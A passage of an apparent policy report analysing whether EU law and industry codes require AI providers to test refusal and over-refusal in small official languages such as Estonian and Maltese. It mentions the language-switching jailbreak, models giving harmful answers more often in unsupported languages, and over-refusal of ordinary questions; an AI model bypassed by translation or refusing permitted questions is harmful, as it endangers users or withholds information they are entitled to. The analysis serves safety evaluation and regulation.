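Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to be comprehensible to the organisations that use it. Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the instructions should be in a language those organisations easily understand. These provisions help a Slovenian hospital read the instructions, but they don't set requirements for the system's answers in Slovenian.

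Annex XI lists what a GPAI provider's technical documentation must contain. The list in DATUREX's *Annex XI* includes the modality of inputs and outputs, such as text or images, but not their languages. For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation methods and results. If Anthropic described its main harmful-request test in this documentation, it would probably name the seven languages, as it does in its system card. A provider could also write "multiple languages" and argue that it had met the requirement.

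The Commission's template for the public summary of training content has a field for the linguistic characteristics of the training data, so a provider might report there that the data included Latvian. A Latvian reader would learn something about how the model came to write Latvian, but not whether it refuses harmful requests in that language.

### Test data from the place of use

Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems, comes closer to a language requirement. The data used to train and test these systems must be sufficiently representative of the people the systems are for. The data must also reflect, as far as the systems' purpose requires, the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use them. Under Article 42, the Act presumes that a system trained and tested on data from that setting meets this second requirement.

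Article 10 doesn't mention language, but a company could hardly comply by testing a system for Estonian schools only in English. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18, which seems to call for testing how the system responds to them.

However, the Estonian school app may not be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes. A chatbot that marks essays would probably count as high-risk, while one that only asks questions and gives hints might not. The classification would depend on what the app's makers intend it to do.

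A company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system becomes the provider of that system and takes on these duties. Unless the chatbot's original provider had ruled out high-risk use, the amended Article 25 then requires it to cooperate, for instance by disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". A company in Tallinn building an exam-marking tool could ask about failures in Estonian, but the original provider might not know of any if it had never tested in Estonian.

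These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for uses such as education, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They will begin on 2 December 2027, over a year after Estonia expanded its AI programme to more schools.

### A ban that depends on refusal

The Omnibus also added a ban that can make it illegal to offer an AI system that fails to refuse certain requests. From 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that generate realistic sexual images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending this use if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

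Suppose an image generator refuses to undress a photo of a classmate when a student asks in English, but does it when she asks in Lithuanian. A regulator could reasonably argue that the safeguards are not reliable, since a Lithuanian student can be expected to write in Lithuanian. This is probably the closest the Act comes to a duty to refuse in every official language, but it covers only a narrow type of harm and does not prescribe a test.

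### Is a scam in Latvian a systemic risk?

Article 55 is concerned with systemic risks, and many of the requests in ordinary refusal tests may not involve one. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
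3. It can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model.

Expert help with a nerve agent is the easiest case, because the language of the request makes little difference to the harm. Someone who gets instructions in Maltese can use them anywhere in Europe.

Fraud is harder to classify. Older models can already write a convincing scam in English, so English scams are not specific to the most advanced models. Scams in good Maltese or Latvian might be, because weaker models have tended to write those languages worse. Ordinary fraud is therefore more likely to meet the first condition for a systemic risk in a small language than in English. The second condition is harder to meet in a small language, because a wave of scams against Maltese pensioners would be serious for Malta but might not have a significant impact on the EU market as a whole.

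Recital 110 supports a broader view, since it mentions the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as a possible systemic risk. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

Over-refusal almost certainly falls outside the definition. If a model won't tell a Lithuanian father which medicines to lock away, its advanced capabilities are not the cause, and a much weaker model could make the same mistake. Widespread over-refusal in one language arguably limits people's right to receive information, especially if schools and public services depend on the model. That might satisfy the second condition but not the first. A provider could therefore meet Article 55 with a model that refused most sensitive questions in Lithuanian, as long as the model handled the dangerous ones properly.

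### Two readings of Article 55

A provider that tests only in English whether its model helps with chemical weapons could argue that it has complied, because Article 55 doesn't mention any language. The omission looks deliberate, since the EU's legislators wrote language rules for certificates and declarations, and two years earlier had told large online platforms to consider linguistic aspects of risk. The Commission would also need a clear legal basis for a fine, and the provider could fairly object that the article didn't require it to test in Latvian. Even the phrase "at Union level" can support this reading, if it means risks to the EU as a whole and not to one member state.

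The opposite reading starts from the purpose of the evaluation, which is to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Union includes Estonia and Malta, so a safeguard that fails in Estonian or Maltese leaves a risk that an English test won't reveal. This argument grows stronger over time because evaluations must reflect the state of the art. Government institutes have now jointly tested models in ten languages, and the RefusEU experiments showed that a model can score well in English and still fail in Slovenian. A provider that ignores such results is not obviously using state-of-the-art methods.

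For severe misuse, the second reading is more convincing. But it requires a provider to look for weaknesses across languages, not to test every official one, so Estonian and Maltese could still be left out. A provider could test Slovenian, Swahili and Korean and make a good case that it had met the requirement. The word "standardised" also favours languages that already have tests. None of the nine public benchmarks compared earlier has a harmful-request test in Estonian, so a provider would have no standard protocol to follow for that language.

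### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the ban on language discrimination that Kanepajs and colleagues cited. Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. Article 51 limits the Charter to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law.

The equal status of the official languages is similarly limited. The European Commission's *Why we translate* traces it to Regulation No 1 of 1958, which governs the languages of the EU's institutions. The regulation is why EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, offers the AI Act in Irish and Maltese, but it does not require a company to make its chatbot safe in either language.

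The Charter can still influence how the Commission applies the Act. Harm to fundamental rights is part of the definition of systemic risk, so large differences in protection between language groups are relevant to a provider's risk assessment. The Commission must also respect the Charter when it supervises providers or approves testing standards, and it would have some trouble defending an EU-wide standard that covered only English, French and German. However, Article 22 of the Charter is too general to determine how many Estonian prompts a test needs.

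### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, is much more explicit about language than the AI Act. Article 34 requires providers of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. They must take account of regional or linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state, so they can't dismiss a risk just because it is found only in a small country such as Estonia.

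Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what linguistic expertise those people have, and how accurate automated moderation is in each language. The AI Act does not require the nearest equivalent for a language model, which would be the share of its responses that are harmless, reported separately for each official language.

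On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that it was the first AI chatbot to come under the act's strictest rules. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The extra duties start in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess risks to minors, mental well-being and elections, among other risks.

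The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is unclear how much of it the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover the part that retrieves information and not the conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The rules should apply if an Estonian teenager asks ChatGPT to search the web for diet pills, but they may not apply if she only tells it that she has stopped eating.

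Article 42 requires only platforms to publish figures by language, so OpenAI doesn't have to publish them for a search engine. But classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have had a drawback, because according to Stan it came with a "safe harbour", a protection from liability.

OpenAI will also have some freedom in how it assesses linguistic risks, since Article 34 does not prescribe a refusal test. The public may not see the assessment until 2028, because providers can wait until three months after they receive the first audit report to publish their risk assessments. Researchers could get evidence sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. A university team in Ljubljana could apply for data on how ChatGPT's search handles questions about self-harm in Slovenian.

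### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. RiskTemplate (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million. The maximum under the Digital Services Act is 6% of turnover.

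The Omnibus left these duties in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the delay as affecting the high-risk rules without rolling back anything already in force. For small languages, this means that Article 10, which comes closest to requiring local test data, will apply later. Article 55 applies now, but its meaning for languages is disputed.

For now, the Commission's power to request information may be more useful than its power to impose fines. It can request providers' test documentation, which could show whether Google's "Multilingual Safety" row includes Latvian, or which languages OpenAI's tests for teenagers cover. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in these documents, so a Latvian customer might never learn what the Commission finds.

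Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It could use its own translators to do this in Maltese or Estonian.

The Commission could make providers report on languages without a new act of Parliament and the Council. Article 53 lets it amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments, although Parliament or the Council can object. Annex XI covers the documentation for the AI Office, and Annex XII covers the information for companies that build on a model. The Commission could amend both to require a list of the languages in which the provider tested refusal and over-refusal, with a result for each. A company in Riga could then check the Latvian result before choosing a model. The change would not require providers to run more tests, but some might add a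 Maltese test to avoid telling customers that they had none.

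## What the Code of Practice and voluntary commitments require

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives much more detail than the AI Act on how a provider should evaluate a model. Independent experts wrote it with input from about 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

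The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

### Where the Code mentions language

The 40-page *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains the Code's rules on evaluating models. It never uses the words "language", "linguistic" or "multilingual", so no rule specifies which languages a signatory must test.

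The only relevant mention of language is in the model documentation form that *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides for signatories. Signatories use the form to give a general description, in about 200 words, of the data used for training, testing and validation. Language is one of the characteristics they are suggested to cover, along with subject and geography. On language, a signatory could write only "mostly English, with over 100 other languages". The AI Office and national authorities can request this description, but companies that build on the model do not receive it automatically.

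If those companies ask, a signatory must give them any additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their product, normally within 14 days. A company in Riga could therefore ask how often the model refuses harmful requests in Latvian. However, the signatory may withhold trade secrets, and it will have no result to give if it has never run that test.

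### What the third draft expected

An earlier draft of the code, the third, from March 2025, seems to have expected providers of multilingual models to evaluate them in all major European languages. This account comes from *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register that opposed the idea. The preamble to the safety rules in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) didn't mention language.

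The submission proposed limiting the requirement to languages that a provider claims to support. It argued that tools and data for measuring systemic risks outside English were scarce, and that the industry should develop multilingual tests together. The final Code goes further than this proposal, as it doesn't require testing in all major languages or even in the supported ones. This doesn't show that the submission caused the change, and the drafters kept other provisions it opposed, such as the listing of harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

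The shortage of tests was real, and RefusEU did not come out until more than a year later. But a rule based on supported languages would have been seriously flawed. On RefusEU, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers far more often in languages Meta doesn't support, and Meta could have followed the rule without finding this out. The rule would also have given providers a reason to claim support for fewer languages.

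The third draft might not have helped the smallest languages much either, since few people would call Maltese a major European language.

### A signatory that tests only in English and French

If a signatory evaluated its model only in English and French, the two official EU languages in Anthropic's main test, the AI Office could object on several grounds, some much stronger than others.

The Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. A signatory could argue that this concerns methods rather than languages, and that most tests for weapons and hacking are in English anyway. The AI Office could answer that the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, and cite the government institutes' ten-language test as an example. The signatory's better reply is that the same rule mentions modalities, such as text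 and images, but not languages.

The principle of contextual risk assessment is less useful to the AI Office. It directs signatories to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee these. A signatory could argue that this list omits the user's language. The AI Office could point to a related rule that evaluations must match the model's expected context of use, including products the signatory knows about. OpenAI helped build the Estonian school app, so it would struggle to argue that use in Estonian was unexpected. However, the examples in that rule are also technical, such as access to tools.

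The AI Office has a much better case on safeguards. Signatories must test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks, and must consider how people have already bypassed those safeguards. Their testers must also be at least as good at getting harmful help from the model as the people likely to misuse it. A signatory that tests only in English and French misses one of the easiest known attacks, translating the request into another language. It could fairly reply that it can't test every language, but it would struggle to defend testing only those two.

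Switching languages to get around a model's refusals is an easy attack to overlook. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code's third draft. Its lists for hacking and weapons both warn that users may get around refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless parts, but neither mentions switching languages.

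English-only testing is easier to defend when the aim is to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, because models usually perform best in English. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing only in English may miss technical knowledge available mainly in other languages. That is probably a bigger concern for Russian or Chinese than for Estonian.

Evaluations must also have external validity, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves in real use. One way to show this is to document how the test differs from real use. The signatory could therefore state that it tested two languages while its users write in many more, and argue that this meets the requirement. The AI Office could then ask what safety margin it added for the untested languages, since the Code requires a margin that reflects such uncertainty. A margin wide enough to cover the gap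 between English and Slovenian in the 70B Llama model after English-only training would make the English result almost useless.

### Which harms these rules cover

All of these arguments apply only to systemic risks. Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
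- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The language of a test matters most for manipulation. An English test can show that a model knows how to make a nerve agent, but not whether it can write persuasive propaganda in Maltese. The definition of manipulation covers decision-makers as well as large populations, and it mentions damage to democratic processes. A signatory might therefore argue that half a million Maltese speakers are not a large population, but the AI Office could still point to the other parts of the definition and to the fact that Malta holds its own elections.

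Signatories must also consider a wider range of possible risks, including those to public mental health, non-discrimination, and freedom of expression and information. Bad advice in Estonian to suicidal teenagers could count as a risk to public mental health, and much weaker protection for Estonian speakers as a risk to non-discrimination. But the listed risks are only examples to draw on, and a signatory can leave one out of its full assessment if it concludes that the risk doesn't meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk.

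Before the Code was final, the digital rights organisation CDT objected to this approach in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that counting only risks from the most advanced capabilities excluded harms to fundamental rights that the AI Act recognises. The objection is especially relevant to small languages, because older and cheaper models often also fail to refuse ordinary harmful requests in Lithuanian.

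The Code does not require signatories to measure how often a model refuses harmless questions (over-refusal) in any language. Its introduction does encourage safeguards that preserve useful abilities, such as ones that prevent biological attacks without unduly limiting medical research.

### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test a model as well. These evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, but not knowledge of any particular language. A signatory could meet this requirement by hiring an English-speaking team of biologists. The AI Office could still ask whether that team could test the safeguards properly, given the argument about jailbreaks.

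If a signatory to the Code looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, it may proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. A search for people who know both Maltese and biological weapons could easily fail, but the Code does not require signatories to look for Maltese speakers.

A signatory can also skip external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has had the full assessment, or one released before the Code was published. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on simple tests of dangerous abilities, and the signatory must not know of any difference between the two that could materially increase the risk.

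The exemption for similarly safe models could let a gap in language testing carry over from one model to the next. Suppose a signatory tested the reference model only in English and French, and the new model gets the same scores in those languages but writes much better Latvian. The signatory could call the new model similarly safe. The AI Office could answer that English scores are not enough to show this, since two models with almost equal English scores on RefusEU had very different scores in Slovenian. The Code also requires a safety margin for missing information, so a signatory relying on the exemption should at least explain why it expects the two models to behave alike in other languages.

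The exemption matters less for a developer's most capable new models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. It is more likely to apply to cheaper models, which a small company might choose for a Maltese chatbot.

### After release

Signatories must keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and regular discussions with people the model affects. A signatory could set up an English feedback form and say it had used one of the suggested methods. The AI Office could reply that the monitoring must be appropriate, and that a company offering a chatbot in Estonia should be able to handle complaints in Estonian.

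If a model's involvement in a serious incident led to a death, the signatory must report it within ten days of learning of the model's role. Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports. If only Estonian newspapers covered a case and nobody at the company read them, the ten-day period might never begin.

The provision on outside researchers may be the most useful one for small languages. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A signatory normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A team at the University of Tartu could apply for access to compare safeguards in Estonian and English if it met the signatory's published criteria. If the team found a serious failure,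 the signatory might have to update its risk assessment, because the Code calls for an update when new evidence undermines earlier evaluations.

The AI Office could also use its own tests. When signatories identify a model's risks, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. If the Office published evidence that safeguards against weapons requests failed in Maltese, signatories could no longer treat the problem as unknown.

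### Who has signed, and what the AI Office receives

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. Signing is a poor guide to how much a developer publishes about languages, since Meta's Llama 3 paper gives more detail than OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

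Signatories give the AI Office much more information than they give the public. They send the Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model. One report can cover several models when their assessments are closely linked.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All that are relevant to understanding systemic risks | A high-level description |
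| Test material | At least five random inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation, and more on request | None required |
| Safeguards | A description of each, with its limitations | A high-level description |
| Refusals | The topics on which the model should refuse | None required |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | Commercially sensitive details, and any that would weaken safeguards |

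Even the public summary is necessary only as far as it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The random samples could indicate whether a test includes languages other than English, even if the report doesn't list them. If half of a test were in other languages, the chance that all five samples would be in English would be about 3%. But five samples are too few to check for one small language. If a test were divided equally among the 24 official languages, five samples would include one in Estonian 19% of the time. The AI Office would need 71 samples for a 95% chance of seeing Estonian, so it would do better to ask for a list of languages.

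The AI Office may not learn much about ordinary refusals from the Model Report. A developer's tests on eating disorders or self-harm belong in the report only if they are relevant to a systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore know whether OpenAI tests requests about nerve agents in Estonian, but not whether it tests the model's responses to an Estonian teenager who is thinking about suicide.

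### The New Delhi commitments

AI companies made a separate promise about languages in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the commitments on 19 February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Greater Kashmir reports that the participants include global frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

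The second commitment concerns multilingual evaluation. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry as saying that companies and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* calls the commitment a clear but non-binding requirement to conduct multilingual evaluations.

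The ministry describes the commitment as making AI work well for more people, which does not seem to clearly include safety testing. A company could pursue that aim by funding an exam benchmark in Tamil without testing refusals. Estonian and Maltese are under-represented in safety tests, but so are thousands of other languages, and a programme launched in India with Indian developers will probably begin with Indian languages. A university in Tallinn or Valletta could still cite the commitment when asking a participating developer to help pay for a benchmark.

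### The industry's own recommendations

The Frontier Model Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a July 2026 brief, the Forum acknowledged that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, they use only a few languages with plenty of text.

The brief covers weapons and advanced cyberattacks, not everyday harms. Because nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in full, it suggests three tiers:

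1. Full testing for high-priority languages, chosen by criteria such as number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of scripts and available resources.
2. Basic testing for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing jailbreaks in more languages than ordinary use would justify, since attackers can choose any language. It also recommends that native speakers write the attacks and that developers check LLM judges separately in each language.

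The brief doesn't assign any official EU language to a tier. Maltese and Irish would probably be in the third. Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian could be in the second or third, depending on how a developer weighed the criteria. Some of these criteria conflict. Having few resources makes a language harder to test, and so less likely to reach the top tier, but it is also a reason to expect weaker safeguards.

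The brief also does not define the safety floor. A developer could set one at a harmful answer rate of 5% and test it with 300 harmful requests in each language. If the model gave no more than eight harmful answers in a language, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate for that language was below 5%. A model with a true rate of 1% would almost always pass, while one with a rate of 3% would pass slightly less than half the time.

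### What the members publish

The brief recommends reporting results by language instead of combining them into one score. Recent cards from the largest members of the group that published it do not do this. Anthropic and Google give only pooled figures, and OpenAI's text names no languages. Google's card predates the brief, but Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs about two months after it. Meta's 2024 paper comes closer to the recommendation than any of these cards.

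The brief also suggests testing the model and the finished product separately. Anthropic does this, reporting results for both the API and claude.ai.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because these cards mostly describe tests of everyday harms, which the brief doesn't cover. The brief also doesn't say that developers should publish results for each language. Elsewhere it calls for openness about methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. So a member could give the AI Office separate results for Latvian and publish only an average without clearly going against the brief.

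### Tiers or equal protection?

There is a good case for putting more effort into languages with more speakers. German is the mother tongue of about 85 million people in the EU, while Estonian is the mother tongue of roughly 870,000 people in Estonia. If each of them sent a model one harmful request, a 1% failure rate in German would produce about 850,000 harmful answers, and a 10% rate in Estonian would produce about 87,000. A developer that could fix only one of these problems should probably fix the German one.

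A developer has to find the problems first, though, and dividing tests among languages by number of speakers is a poor way to do that. Suppose the developer can afford to have native speakers grade 12,000 answers across the 24 official EU languages, and the model's true rate of harmless responses is 90% in each.

| How the developer divides 12,000 answers | German | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| By share of native speakers | 2,280 answers, ± 1.2 points | 23 answers, ± 12 points |
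| Equally among 24 languages | 500 answers, ± 2.6 points | 500 answers, ± 2.6 points |

Dividing the answers equally among languages makes the German result slightly less precise and the Estonian one far more precise, because the first few hundred answers in a language add much more information than the next two thousand.

Developers who allocate testing by risk also have reason to test many languages when the harm can cross borders. But in that case neither a language's official status nor its number of native speakers matters much, and a developer might learn more from testing Zulu than a sixth small European language.

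Equal protection is more relevant to harms that fall on a language's own speakers. An Estonian pupil using a school chatbot that replies only in Estonian can't avoid its weaknesses by switching to English. A government would struggle to justify giving her a less reliable safeguard because her language has fewer speakers, particularly in a union that treats all its official languages as equal. Kanepajs and colleagues proposed mandatory reporting in all 24 languages, which would at least have made such differences visible.

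Official EU status is an imperfect way to decide who gets this protection. It covers Irish, although most Irish speakers can easily use English. It leaves out Catalan and also Russian, the mother tongue of many people in Estonia. A country's schools and public services should test the languages their users write in, even if those are not official EU languages.

A developer could protect speakers of all 24 official languages equally without running the same number of tests in each. It could apply one minimum safety standard to every language, then test further where there are more users or greater risks. The Forum justifies tiers on the grounds that 7,000 languages are too many to test in full. Full testing is manageable for 24. At the rates estimated earlier for translation, review and grading, testing one model with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in each official language would cost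 about $29,000 to $84,000.

The harmless requests are essential, because the brief's floor sets no limit on over-refusal.
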